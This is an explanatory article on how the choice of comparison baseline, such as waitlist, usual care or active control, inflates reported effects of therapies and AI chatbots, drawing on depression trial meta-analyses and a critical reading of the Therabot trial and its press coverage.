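# How the choice of comparison baseline inflates claims about AI systems

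## What a baseline is and how it changes a result

A baseline, or comparator, is the result with which an AI system's result is compared. Almost every favourable claim about an AI system involves one. When a company reports that its therapy chatbot relieves depression, the baseline is how people fared without the chatbot. When a laboratory reports that a model outscores doctors on a diagnostic test, the baseline is the doctors' score. Claims that a self-driving car crashes less often than a human driver, or that a new model is safer than an old one, also rest on a baseline. In each case, the claimed improvement is the difference between two results, so its size depends on the baseline as much as on the system, and a mediocre system can show a large gain if the baseline is poor enough.

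The best evidence on how much a baseline can change a result comes from trials of psychological treatments, including some delivered through apps and websites. Researchers have tested similar treatments against many different baselines in hundreds of trials, so they can estimate the effect of that choice. Their terms apply to AI with little change.

### Counterfactuals and randomisation

Suppose a person with depression uses a chatbot for eight weeks and feels better. The chatbot may have helped, but depression often lifts by itself. Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, cite an estimate that about a third of untreated cases remit within six months, meaning that the person no longer meets the criteria for the diagnosis. To know what the chatbot did, one would need the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person without it.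 If Y(1) is the person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without, the effect is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

and nobody can ever observe both terms for one person.

Randomisation avoids this problem for groups. Researchers assign the treatment at random, regardless of how ill or hopeful people are, so with enough participants the two groups would, on average, have done equally well under the same conditions. The untreated group can then substitute for the missing counterfactual, and the difference between the group averages at the end of the trial estimates the treatment's average effect.

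The treated group's improvement from start to finish combines the effect of the treatment with spontaneous recovery and with the tendency of people who enrol at their worst to drift back towards their usual state. Harrer and colleagues complain that many mental health trials still report this change as the treatment effect. A before-and-after claim also has a baseline, which is the unstated assumption that nothing would have changed without the treatment.

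Researchers running a randomised trial still have to decide what "without the treatment" means. People who do not get the chatbot might get nothing, see their usual doctor, or use a different app.

### Waitlists, usual care and active controls

A waitlist control is a trial group that gets nothing during the study and has a promise of the treatment afterwards. Cochrane's *Control interventions in randomised trials for people with a mental health disorder* (2022), a review from an international network that assesses medical evidence, distinguishes it from a no-treatment control, whose members have no such promise. People in either group may still find care outside the study. A care-as-usual group gets whatever care is normally available. An active control gets another activity or treatment, one that resembles the tested treatment as closely as possible in the attention it involves and the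 benefit people expect from it. If the substitute copies the look of the treatment but lacks the ingredient that supposedly works, it is a placebo or sham. Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, describe one from a trial of a video game meant to improve attention in children with ADHD: the control children played a word game in which they connected letters to spell words. (Several of these authors work for a company that makes digital treatments.)

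The terms "usual care" and "active control" can each describe different comparators. Dawson, Turner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 trial protocols in *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials*. They point out that usual care can differ between clinics and countries and over time, and the protocols varied greatly in how much they disclosed about it. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations for trials of health apps, reserves "active control" for existing treatments of proven value, while other researchers apply the term to computer games.

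Even a carefully designed active control may fall short of the treatment it is compared with. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019), the report of an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, discusses a trial that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with psychoeducation, which teaches patients about their condition. Both groups had 16 sessions, but the psychoeducation sessions were half an hour shorter, and 73% of that group completed at least 12 sessions, compared with 87% of the therapy group. The panel uses "formidability" to mean how much improvement the comparator itself produces, which determines how large the treatment's advantage will look more than the comparator's label does.

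### Effect size and the baseline gap

Trials measure depression on different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common unit called the effect size. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Hedges' g is an effect size corrected for small samples. With 50 people in each group, the correction multiplies the figure by about 0.99. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a rule of thumb that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

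The following numbers are invented. A trial randomises people to an AI chatbot or to one of three control groups. Everyone fills in a depression scale on which higher scores are worse. The standard deviation is 5, and the calculations leave out the small-sample correction.

| Group (invented data) | Average at start | Average at end | Improvement | Chatbot's advantage | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
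| AI chatbot | 20 | 14 | 6 | | |
| Waitlist | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Care as usual | 20 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Active control | 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The chatbot is the same in every row, and so are the people who used it. Its effect is nevertheless large, medium or fairly small depending on the row a press release quotes. (A before-and-after claim would do better still: six points divided by five is 1.2.)

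The rows are connected by simple arithmetic. Call the difference in outcome between two baselines that could have served for the same claim the baseline gap. Then

effect against the weak baseline = effect against the strong baseline + baseline gap

If A, W and S are the improvements of the AI group, the weak baseline and the strong baseline, then A − W = (A − S) + (S − W). For the chatbot, the waitlist is the weak baseline and the active control is the strong one, so 0.8 = 0.3 + 0.5. The 0.5 is the difference between two groups that never used the chatbot, and it makes up more than half of the "large" effect.

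In *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) state the same relation as a subtraction, in which a trial's effect size is the effect in the experimental group minus the effect in the control group. Researchers can study the difference between control conditions separately because it does not involve the treatment. Cochrane reviewers collected 96 trials that compared one control condition with another, reasoning that any difference between controls "translates directly" into the estimated effect of a treatment. They rated the quality of that evidence as low to very low.

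The identity is exact within a single trial. Across trials, it holds only to the extent that the treated groups do equally well, and people who volunteer for a waitlist trial may differ from patients whose doctors refer them to a study. It also requires the same standard deviation throughout. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”*, took 395 trials of psychotherapy for depression against control groups and calculated the pooled effect in several defensible ways. They varied the standard deviation used in the denominator, whether they compared final scores or changes, and the assumed correlation between scores before and after treatment. The pooled effect ranged from 0.65 to 1.24. In the invented trial, a standard deviation of 4 instead of 5 would raise the effect against the waitlist from 0.8 to 1.0 with the same difference in scores.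 So two effect sizes show the gap between their baselines only if researchers calculated both the same way. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, used one database and one main method, and still found an average effect of 0.95 in waitlist trials against 0.63 in care-as-usual trials.

Both of those averages have a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain an estimate is because of chance. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 50 people in each group of the invented trial, the interval around the chatbot's four-point advantage over the waitlist runs from about 2 to 6 points. The interval around its 1.5-point advantage over the active control runs from about −0.5 to 3.5. Because that range includes zero,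 by the usual convention the researchers could not report that the chatbot beat the active control. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a trial counts as a success. More participants would narrow both intervals, but around different numbers, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for the choice of comparator.

### Absolute and relative differences

Many AI results are percentages, which people can compare by subtraction or by division. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. Against a baseline of 80%, it gains 10 percentage points and halves the errors, from 20 per hundred questions to 10. Against a baseline of 88%, it gains 2 points and cuts the errors by a sixth, from 12 to 10. "Halves the errors" sounds better than "gains 10 points", but it leaves out the baseline's score. A model that improves from 99.8% to 99.9% also halves the errors,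 though it answers only one more question in a thousand correctly.

Ratios of good outcomes exaggerate in a further way. A weak baseline enlarges the difference and also shrinks the number by which one divides it. Cuijpers and colleagues estimated how many patients responded to treatment, in the sense that their symptoms fell by half. In waitlist trials the rates were 42% with therapy and 16% without; in care-as-usual trials they were 36% and 19%. By subtraction, therapy added 26 points in the waitlist trials and 17 in the others, so the advantage was about half as large again. As a percentage increase in responders it was 163% against 89%, nearly double. (Some of this comes from the treated groups, which responded somewhat more often in the waitlist trials, though that difference was not statistically significant.)

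A weaker baseline increases the relative cut in errors less than it increases the absolute gain, because the relative cut is divided by the baseline's larger error rate. Moving from the 88% baseline to the 80% one multiplies the absolute gain by five but the relative cut by only three. Both measures are valid, and readers can calculate them from the two underlying percentages, but not from the ratio alone.

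### Correct results and overstated claims

A waitlist comparison can still correctly show whether a treatment is better than waiting. In the invented trial, people who used the chatbot ended four points better off than people who waited.

Freedland and colleagues sort comparators by the question each one helps to answer. Waitlists and no-treatment groups show whether a treatment works at all. Usual care, or an established rival treatment, shows how well it works relative to something a patient could actually have instead. Placebos and attention-matched activities help to explain why it works, for instance whether a therapy's content matters or only the regular contact. Even similar comparators can lead to different results. Family doctors in the United States have a guideline for helping patients stop smoking but follow it inconsistently. A new programme might look useful when tested against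 what doctors currently do, but add little when tested against care that follows the guideline. Freedland and colleagues regard both trials as legitimate. A health service deciding what to buy this year would want the comparison with current practice, while one that already plans to enforce the guideline would want the comparison with guideline care.

Wording that drops or changes the baseline can inflate a claim. In the 2023 primer, Harrer and colleagues describe someone concluding from a successful waitlist trial that therapists should now deliver a new psychotherapy. That doesn't follow, because the trial compared the therapy with waiting, not with what therapists already do for their patients. For the chatbot, "users improved more than people on a waiting list" is accurate. "The chatbot has a large effect on depression" omits the baseline, so readers will most likely compare the chatbot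 with whatever they would otherwise do about their own depression. "The chatbot outperforms existing care" substitutes a baseline that gives a different result. Even "better than nothing" is a slight overstatement, since people on a waiting list may do worse than people who are neither treated nor promised treatment.

An overstated claim therefore differs from a wrong result. A result is wrong when the number itself is off, for example because the analysts ignored patients who disliked the treatment and dropped out. Better data or a better analysis would fix it. An overstated claim may rest on a correct number. An independent team could repeat the trial with ten times the participants and get 0.8 again, and the claim would be just as overstated. Fixing the claim requires either rewording it or running the comparison it implies.

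### Baselines that are too strong

A poorly chosen baseline can also make a treatment look worse than it is. Mohr and colleagues warn that an inappropriate control can lead a trial to overestimate a treatment or "kill off a potentially useful treatment". Part of the reason is that smaller differences take larger trials to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8, a trial needs about 25 people in each group; for an effect of 0.3, it needs about 175. Harrer and colleagues cite a review that put the typical mental health trial's chance of detecting the effect it was looking for at 23%. A small trial against a strong comparator will usually find no significant difference even when the treatment works, and readers may then conclude that the treatment is no better. Freedland and colleagues caution against that conclusion, because showing that two treatments are about equally good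 takes a trial designed for that purpose.

An active control can also contain part of what makes the treatment work. Lutz and colleagues observe that a digital control that people enjoy and open every day gives them structure and pleasant activity, both of which can relieve symptoms. If they do, the trial subtracts a real benefit of the tested app from its measured effect. That is fair if the developers claim that their therapeutic content makes the difference, but too harsh if they claim only that the app helps.

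Mohr and colleagues accept weak baselines early in a treatment's development, when the more likely harm is abandoning a useful treatment. They ask for strong baselines later, when the more likely harm is that clinics adopt a useless one. By this standard, comparing a treatment with a waitlist is good practice in a small first trial. But the effect size from that trial is misleading if people still cite it as the treatment's effect when deciding whether to use the treatment instead of something else.

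## Why waiting lists enlarge treatment effects

In the invented chatbot trial, the gap between the waitlist and care as usual was 0.3, which is close to the real figure for psychotherapy for depression. Cuijpers and colleagues calculated their two averages, 0.95 against waitlists and 0.63 against usual care, from 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants. Of these trials, 141 used a waitlist as the control and 195 used usual care (three used both). All the treatments involved some human support, in person, by telephone or alongside a self-help programme, and none of the participants were hospital inpatients. The confidence intervals, 0.85 to 1.04 for the waitlist trials and 0.55 to 0.71 for the usual-care trials, are far enough apart that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

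The same group had reached a similar figure in *Psychotherapies for depression* (2021) using a network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many different treatments and controls in one model. Patients in usual care did better than those on a waitlist by 0.29 (interval 0.14 to 0.45). Cuijpers and colleagues note that antidepressants beat placebo pills by about as much, 0.30. Replacing usual care with a waitlist can therefore add roughly the benefit of an antidepressant to a therapy's apparent effect.

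### Other differences between the trials

Only three trials had both kinds of control group, so nearly all of the comparison is between different trials, which were not randomly assigned a kind of control group. The waitlist trials more often recruited from the general community and more often tested guided self-help. Fewer of them tested individual therapy or concerned depression around childbirth, and the trials were about two years older on average. Any of these differences might enlarge an effect even if the waitlist itself did not.

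Cuijpers and colleagues ran a meta-regression, a model that predicts each trial's effect size from several of its characteristics at once. They included every characteristic on which the two kinds of trial differed significantly. The type of control group still predicted the effect size (p < 0.001). If the control group made no difference, a link at least this strong would turn up less than once in a thousand times.

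They also repeated the comparison without extreme results, then with only the trials at low risk of bias, and then with a correction for publication bias, the tendency of favourable results to be published more often. The estimated benefit of therapy across both kinds of trial fell from 0.77 to 0.70, then 0.62, then 0.43. The waitlist trials had significantly larger effects every time, so some gap remains after each check, though it may not stay at 0.32. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* describes a broader check of 4,281 meta-analyses, run to cover all reasonable combinations of trials and methods. Those with waitlist controls again gave larger effects than those with usual care or other controls.

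The adjustment could include only what the database recorded, and it did not cover, for example, how many patients in each kind of trial took medication. Only 36% of the trials had a low risk of bias. Results also varied far more within each kind of trial than chance would produce, so 0.95 and 0.63 are averages of widely differing results, and some usual-care trials will have found larger effects than some waitlist trials.

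### Where the gap arises

A larger effect against waitlists could mean that the treated patients did better in those trials or that the control patients did worse. To distinguish these explanations, Cuijpers and colleagues calculated how much each group improved during the trial.

| Improvement from start to end (95% interval) | Waitlist trials | Care-as-usual trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
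| Treated groups | 1.52 (1.41 to 1.62) | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.58) | 0.08 |
| Control groups | 0.37 (0.28 to 0.46) | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.78) | 0.27 |

Most of the gap comes from the control groups. People on waitlists improved a little more than half as much as people in usual care, while the treated groups improved by nearly the same amount in both kinds of trial. (Subtracting one row from the other does not give exactly 0.95 and 0.63, because these figures use the spread of scores at the start of the trial, not at the end, and some trials did not report enough data to calculate them.)

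This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The difference between the control groups remained significant after adjustment for trial characteristics, but not after correction for publication bias. The treated groups may also contribute to the gap. After adjusting for differences between the trials, Cuijpers and colleagues found that treated patients were somewhat more likely to respond in waitlist trials than in usual-care trials. They put little weight on that result because they had run many tests.

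The control groups could differ because usual care helps people or because being on a waiting list holds them back. If usual care helps, a waitlist still fairly represents what happens without treatment, and 0.95 is a reasonable estimate of how much better therapy is than nothing. If being on a waiting list holds people back, a waitlist trial exaggerates therapy's advantage even over no treatment.

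### Help received in usual care

If the gap reflects the help that people get in usual care, it should shrink when usual care amounts to little. Munder, Geisshüsler and colleagues (2022), in *Intensity of Treatment as Usual and Its Impact*, tested this on 89 trials of psychotherapy for depression, 42 with usual care and 47 with a waitlist. They scored each control group from 0 to 6, with a point for each of the following:

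- everyone in the group received some treatment for depression
- everyone had unrestricted access to usual care
- those who received treatment got care specialised for depression
- mental health professionals provided it
- the providers had access to training or supervision
- patients received a minimum dose.

The average score was 0.58. Only 9 of the 42 usual-care trials documented that everyone in the control group had received any treatment for depression, and only 12 documented that people were free to seek it. In many trials, then, "usual care" was close to a waiting list, except that participants weren't promised treatment later.

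Therapy had an effect of 0.68 against waitlists. The effect was almost the same, 0.63, against usual care with no documented treatment, but only 0.32 against usual care with some. Munder and colleagues scored usual care on its documented treatment and had planned in advance to test whether the score mattered. It did, though only just by their main test. They chose to split the scores into zero and one or more after seeing the data. All these figures leave out four trials with extremely large effects.

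In their regression, the score explained part of the gap. Without those four trials, effects were about 0.23 larger against waitlists than against usual care. Adding the score to the model reduced the difference to about 0.14, which was no longer significant. The true share is probably higher, because Munder and colleagues counted missing information as zero. If a trial gave its control patients good care but didn't report it, they would look like an untreated group that did surprisingly well.

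This is the best-supported of the proposed causes, but it doesn't rule out some harm from waiting. The difference between waitlists and the most minimal form of usual care was 0.05, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about −0.16 to 0.25, which would include a modest effect of waiting.

### Waiting to change

Another explanation is that people on a waiting list put off trying to change until the help they signed up for arrives, because the researchers have told them when to expect it. Someone in usual care has no such date and may see a doctor or start exercising. Cuijpers and colleagues favour this explanation, but their data show only that waitlist groups improved less, which a lack of care would also cause.

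To isolate the effect of waiting, researchers need two groups that receive the same thing and differ only in what they believe about it. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013) made this comparison among problem drinkers in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*. They advertised in Toronto newspapers for people "concerned about their drinking" and enrolled 185 whose questionnaire scores indicated hazardous or harmful drinking. The participants averaged about 35 drinks a week.

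Researchers posted every participant a personalised report on their drinking, generated by a website that earlier trials had found effective. In the covering letter, they told a randomly chosen half that they were in the intervention group and that the report was the intervention. They told the other half that they were in the waiting list group, that the intervention would arrive in four weeks, and that some information about their drinking was enclosed in the meantime. Four weeks later, 157 people returned a second questionnaire.

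The two groups did not differ significantly on the three outcomes the researchers had planned to compare. People told they were waiting had about 1.5 more drinks a week (95% interval 2.7 fewer to 5.7 more), after adjustment for how much they drank at the start and how far they had already begun to change. Weekly drinking at the end of the study had a standard deviation of about 16 drinks, so the interval covers effect sizes from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. That range includes both zero and 0.29, the entire gap in the depression network, so the trial was too small to show whether waiting explains all of that gap or none of it.

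The groups did differ on a fourth outcome. After four weeks, 27.6% of people told they were being treated were drinking within Canada's safe drinking guidelines, compared with 13.6% of those told they were waiting. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for that 14-point difference is roughly 2 to 27 points. The researchers added this outcome after the study had started, and they acknowledge that one significant result out of four is weak evidence.

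Among the half of the sample who had already begun to act on their drinking when they joined, weekly drinking fell from 32.6 to 14.5 drinks in those told they were being treated and from 35.5 to 21.4 in those told they were waiting. In the other half, the label made no visible difference, and both groups ended at about 25 drinks. This is what one would expect if a waiting list interrupts efforts that people are already making, since someone making no effort has nothing to put off. But the interval for this interaction just touched zero for weekly drinking, though the result was clearer for the largest number of drinks on one occasion. The researchers also had not fixed their analysis plan in advance. They describe change in the waiting group as "arrested", which is too strong, since those who had already begun to act still cut their drinking by about 14 drinks a week.

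Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The trial had no third group that received the report without a label, so a difference could have come from a harmful effect of the word "waiting" or a helpful effect of the word "intervention". Cunningham and colleagues add that people may have read the report more carefully when they thought it was the treatment.

### Expectation and disappointment

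People who expect a treatment to work often do better. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes*, a review of digital mental health treatment, cites a trial of psychological treatments for pain in which people who started with positive expectations were more than twice as likely to have a good outcome. Their optimism may not have caused this, since some of them may have been optimistic because their problems were easier to treat. In a waitlist trial, the treated group expects to improve now, while the control group expects to improve later, which could widen the difference between them.

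That would make waitlists worse than a convincing placebo. Why they would be worse than usual care is less obvious, because people in a usual-care group also know they have missed the new treatment. Expectation explains this gap only if a promise of later treatment lowers people's hopes for the next few weeks more than no promise does. Such an effect would be hard to distinguish from waiting to change, and Cunningham and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the two.

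Disappointment is a common but poor explanation for why waitlist groups do worse than usual-care groups. People who join a trial hoping for a new treatment may give up or do worse if they don't get it. But people on a waitlist will get the treatment eventually, so they have less reason for disappointment than people in usual care. If disappointment mattered much, waitlist groups should do better than usual-care groups. *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice*, a policy paper, discusses a trial in which patients received either psilocybin or an ordinary antidepressant. Some researchers suspect that the antidepressant group improved unusually little because its members had hoped for psilocybin. To reduce disappointment, they suggest offering the psychedelic to everyone once the main results are in, which is the same promise a waitlist makes.

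Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Is psychotherapy effective?* that patients may feel encouraged by the prospect of good therapy within a few months, in which case comparisons with a waitlist would underestimate the effect of treatment. They report little evidence that patients on trial waitlists become demoralised.

### Whether waiting does harm

The claim that waiting lists do active harm comes mainly from *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014). A nocebo is an inert treatment that makes people worse because they expect it to. The researchers combined 49 trials, with 2,730 participants, in a network comparing cognitive behavioural therapy, psychological placebo, waitlist and no treatment, and estimated how people given no treatment would have fared compared with people on a waitlist.

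None of the trials compared a waitlist with no treatment directly, so the network method estimates the difference from trials that compared each of them with therapy. Suppose therapy beats a waitlist by a wide margin in some trials and beats no treatment by a narrow margin in others. If therapy works equally well in both sets, then no treatment must be better than a waitlist, by the difference between the margins.

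Furukawa and colleagues compared the odds of responding, which are the number of people who respond divided by the number who do not. They estimated that the odds were 2.9 times as high for people who were neither given nor promised treatment as for people on a waitlist (odds ratio 2.9, interval 1.3 to 5.7).

The result was fragile. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers tried to adjust for publication bias, and they could not run their planned analyses of high-quality trials alone. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, noted that only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias and that small trials gave systematically different results, particularly those comparing therapy with a waitlist. *Waiting list may be a ‘nocebo’ condition in psychotherapy trials*, a conference abstract by Noma, Honyashiki and colleagues on the same kind of network,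 reports that the odds ratio dropped to 1.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.3, when 12 trials that contributed to this pattern were removed.

A larger network meta-analysis, *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021), combined 123 trials with 12,596 participants and again found that the waitlist was the weakest control. Compared with the waitlist, the odds of responding were 1.93 times as high with no treatment (interval 1.30 to 2.86), about twice as high with a psychological placebo and 2.66 times as high with a placebo pill. The no-treatment estimate is smaller than the 2014 one and considerably more precise.

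More trials reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't help if the two sets of trials enrolled different kinds of people. Munder and colleagues (2018) make this their main objection to the 2014 analysis. The comparisons with no treatment came from only six trials, and none of their participants had sought treatment for depression. Researchers had selected students or found members of the public through screening, and most participants had mild to moderate symptoms. In the trial that supplied more than half of them, treatment had an effect of only 0.17. The waitlist trials included people who had sought help. If therapy does less for people who never asked for it, the small difference between therapy and no treatment will make receiving no treatment look more beneficial than it is in the network analysis.

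The size of the estimate also counts against a causal reading. In the waitlist trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled, 16% of the control patients responded. If their odds had been 2.9 times as high, about 36% would have responded without any treatment. That matches the response rate among patients who received therapy in the usual-care trials, and is nearly twice the 19% rate among patients in usual care. Even the later odds ratio of 1.93 implies a rate of about 27%. It is hard to believe that untreated people recover more often than people under a doctor's care just because they are not on a waiting list. More likely, the no-treatment groups consisted of people with a better prognosis.

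Munder and colleagues also defend the waitlist on principle. They argue that if people on a waitlist put off seeking help, as critics say, then they resemble depressed people who receive no treatment, which is the comparison needed to find out whether therapy is better than nothing. This answers the objection that people on waitlists miss out on care, but not the objection that they also abandon efforts of their own that they would otherwise have made, as some of the Toronto drinkers may have done. Munder and colleagues don't deny that effects are larger against waitlists. In their own reanalysis of individual and group therapy for adults with diagnosed depression, the effect was 0.75 against waitlists and 0.31 against usual care.

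Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, offer different grounds for rejecting the suspicion of a nocebo effect. They measured changes over time in 11,803 control participants from 107 trials of digital treatments for depression, and found that symptoms fell in all the main types of control group. On waitlists, the change between 9 and 24 weeks after the start was −0.29 (interval −0.48 to −0.10), where a minus sign means fewer symptoms. This change over time matches the 0.29 in the depression network only by coincidence, since that figure is a difference between groups.

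Improvement among people on waitlists refutes only the strongest claim, that waitlists make people get worse. Furukawa and colleagues claimed that people on a waitlist do worse than they would have done without one, and measuring change over time cannot test that. If people would have improved by 0.5 without a waitlist but improved by 0.29 on one, the waitlist did harm even though the average score got better. *Two in one*, a trial of an internet programme for people with both chronic pain and depressive symptoms, uses the same kind of before-and-after comparison to conclude that its waitlist probably did not inflate the effect, since the waitlist group improved notably.

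Tong and colleagues' figures for usual care are also inconclusive. Those groups improved by 0.95, more than three times as much as the waitlist groups, but they were measured 25 to 48 weeks after the start, when people had had much longer to recover. Trials with stronger controls are better evidence on the separate question of how much the choice of control changes the measured benefit of apps and chatbots.

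### Differences between conditions and settings

Most of this evidence comes from adults seeking treatment for depression. Caldwell, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness*, looked for the same pattern in school programmes that aim to prevent anxiety and depression. They used a network of 90 studies to compare cognitive behavioural programmes with six kinds of control, separating waitlists, no intervention and the usual curriculum, which earlier reviews had often merged.

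In universal programmes, which all pupils attend whether or not they have symptoms, the type of control made no clear difference. For anxiety, waitlists and no intervention gave almost identical results.

Results differed for targeted programmes, which are for pupils with early symptoms or a higher risk. Pupils who received no intervention ended up less anxious than pupils on a waitlist, by 0.37 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.66). The programmes beat waitlists by 0.33 but had no advantage over no intervention, which the estimate favoured by 0.04. A reviewer could therefore conclude that these programmes reduce anxiety or that they do nothing, depending on which comparison the studies used. For depression, the estimate also favoured no intervention over a waitlist, but by only 0.17, and the interval included zero.

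This pattern would make sense if waiting matters only to people who want help. Most pupils in a universal programme have no particular problem and nothing to wait for, much like the Toronto drinkers who had not yet begun to change. But the pattern could also arise if the waitlist does nothing. Like the depression networks, this one compares pupils across different studies, and some of its other results seem to reflect differences between the studies rather than effects of the control groups. For anxiety, targeted programmes beat supportive sessions, such as general guidance without any cognitive behavioural content, by 0.62 standard deviations. Since the programmes did no better than no intervention, the network implies that supportive sessions left pupils about two thirds of a standard deviation more anxious than leaving them alone. That is possible, but an unusual set of studies seems more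 likely, and the same could be true of the waitlist result. The analysis of anxiety in targeted programmes included only 24 studies, and Caldwell and colleagues, who call their findings exploratory, made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

Every psychological explanation of the gap depends on pupils knowing that a programme is coming. Otherwise, they can't put off changing until it starts or pin their hopes on it. In school trials, the promise may go to the head teacher instead. Caldwell and colleagues asked researchers, among other things, whether participants in waitlist groups had known they would get the programme later, but only 45% of their enquiries received an answer, too few to compare informed pupils with uninformed ones.

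## What happens to digital therapy and chatbot results under stronger controls

Most of the therapies in these trials came with support from a person. Chatbots that offer therapy without that support are newer, and researchers have tested them in far fewer trials. The best-known trial, a 2025 test of a chatbot named Therabot, used a waitlist as the control group. Other researchers have compared chatbots with a workbook, a children's book club and group therapy, and they found no advantage for the chatbot in two of the three comparisons.

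### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot on a large language model, so it writes its own replies, whereas most earlier therapy chatbots selected prewritten ones. They trained it on therapist-patient dialogues that experts had written for the purpose. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults across the United States through online advertisements. All reported serious symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems.

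For four weeks, 106 participants received daily prompts to talk to Therabot. For the next four weeks, they could still use it but got no prompts. The other 104 participants were on a waitlist and received Therabot after the eight weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

Over the first four weeks, Therabot users' scores on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire fell by 6.13 points on average, while the scores of people on the waitlist fell by 2.63. After eight weeks, the average falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Heinz and colleagues note that clinicians regard a fall of five points or more as meaningful. The Therabot group's average fall exceeded that threshold, but the threshold describes one person's change over time. The difference between the groups measures what the chatbot added, and it was 3.5 points at four weeks and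 3.7 at eight.

For the other two conditions, The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports four-week effect sizes of 0.84 for anxiety (95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37). Both are large by Cohen's rule of thumb, but the intervals include fairly small effects.

Heinz and colleagues derived their effect sizes from log-odds ratios instead of directly from the group averages. An odds ratio of this kind compares the two groups' odds of having a low score rather than a high one. The usual conversion is

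effect size ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds ratio)

so an effect of 0.84 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 4.6. The conversion assumes that scores follow a particular bell-shaped curve, and when they don't, it can give a different answer from the direct method. For depression, dividing the 3.5-point difference by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6.1, gives 0.58, a medium effect. Either method is defensible. But a reader who sets Therabot's 0.84 for anxiety beside the 0.95 that Cuijpers and colleagues found for psychotherapy for depression is comparing different conditions and different calculations.

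### The 51% reduction

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* instead reported that people with depression "experienced a 51% average reduction in symptoms". Anxiety fell by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. It said the trial "consisted of 106 people", which is the size of the Therabot group alone. It mentioned the control group further down but gave none of that group's results for depression or anxiety.

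The 51% appears to be a before-and-after change within the Therabot group. Dartmouth's graphic gives it as the result after eight weeks, when that group's average score had fallen by 7.93 points, so the average starting score was probably about 15.5 (7.93 ÷ 0.51). Because the researchers assigned people at random, the waitlist group should have started at a similar level, and its fall of 4.22 points would be a reduction of about 27%.

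On these figures, the waitlist group improved by 27%, and Therabot added about 24 percentage points to that. In points, the waitlist group improved by 4.22, more than half of the Therabot group's 7.93. Final scores would be about 7.6 for the Therabot group and 11.3 for the waitlist group. A headline could accurately have said that Therabot users ended with scores about a third lower than people who waited, which is still a considerable benefit.

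Nicholas Jacobson, the Therabot trial's senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of people with access to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". No group in the trial saw a therapist, so this comparison relies on before-and-after changes in other studies, and those changes include spontaneous recovery. The trial also reported that users formed a bond with Therabot as strong as patients form with therapists, but the ratings for human therapists again came from earlier research.

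In MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), the claim became that AI bots can deliver therapy with "as much efficacy as — or more than — human clinicians". Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeated the original 51% figure more than a year after it was first reported. Cheng's digest for doctors, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (2026), reported that the controls were on a waitlist but rated the evidence "1 (Excellent)". A high grade is understandable for a randomised design, but it doesn't show how Therabot compares with the care a patient could get instead.

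### Objections to the design

Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, objected in a letter to the editor published by MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, that the control group did nothing. Michaels wrote that talking about one's problems usually helps, even if the listener is a friend, a pet or a journal. If so, much of the difference between the groups might come from regular conversation with any listener. The objection doesn't refute the basic result, because Therabot would still have helped people who had nobody to talk to. But it weakens the case for one of the three likely reasons Heinz and colleagues gave for Therabot's success, its grounding in proven therapies.

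Michaels also pointed out that Therabot's developers ran the trial themselves. This is common for the first trial of a new treatment and does not change the baseline, but it is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the work.

Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope or disappointment could have affected their answers. The Mental Elf notes this lack of blinding, and also that roughly 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. Random assignment should have spread these people across both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference in results, but they do make the waitlist a mixture of no care and ordinary care.

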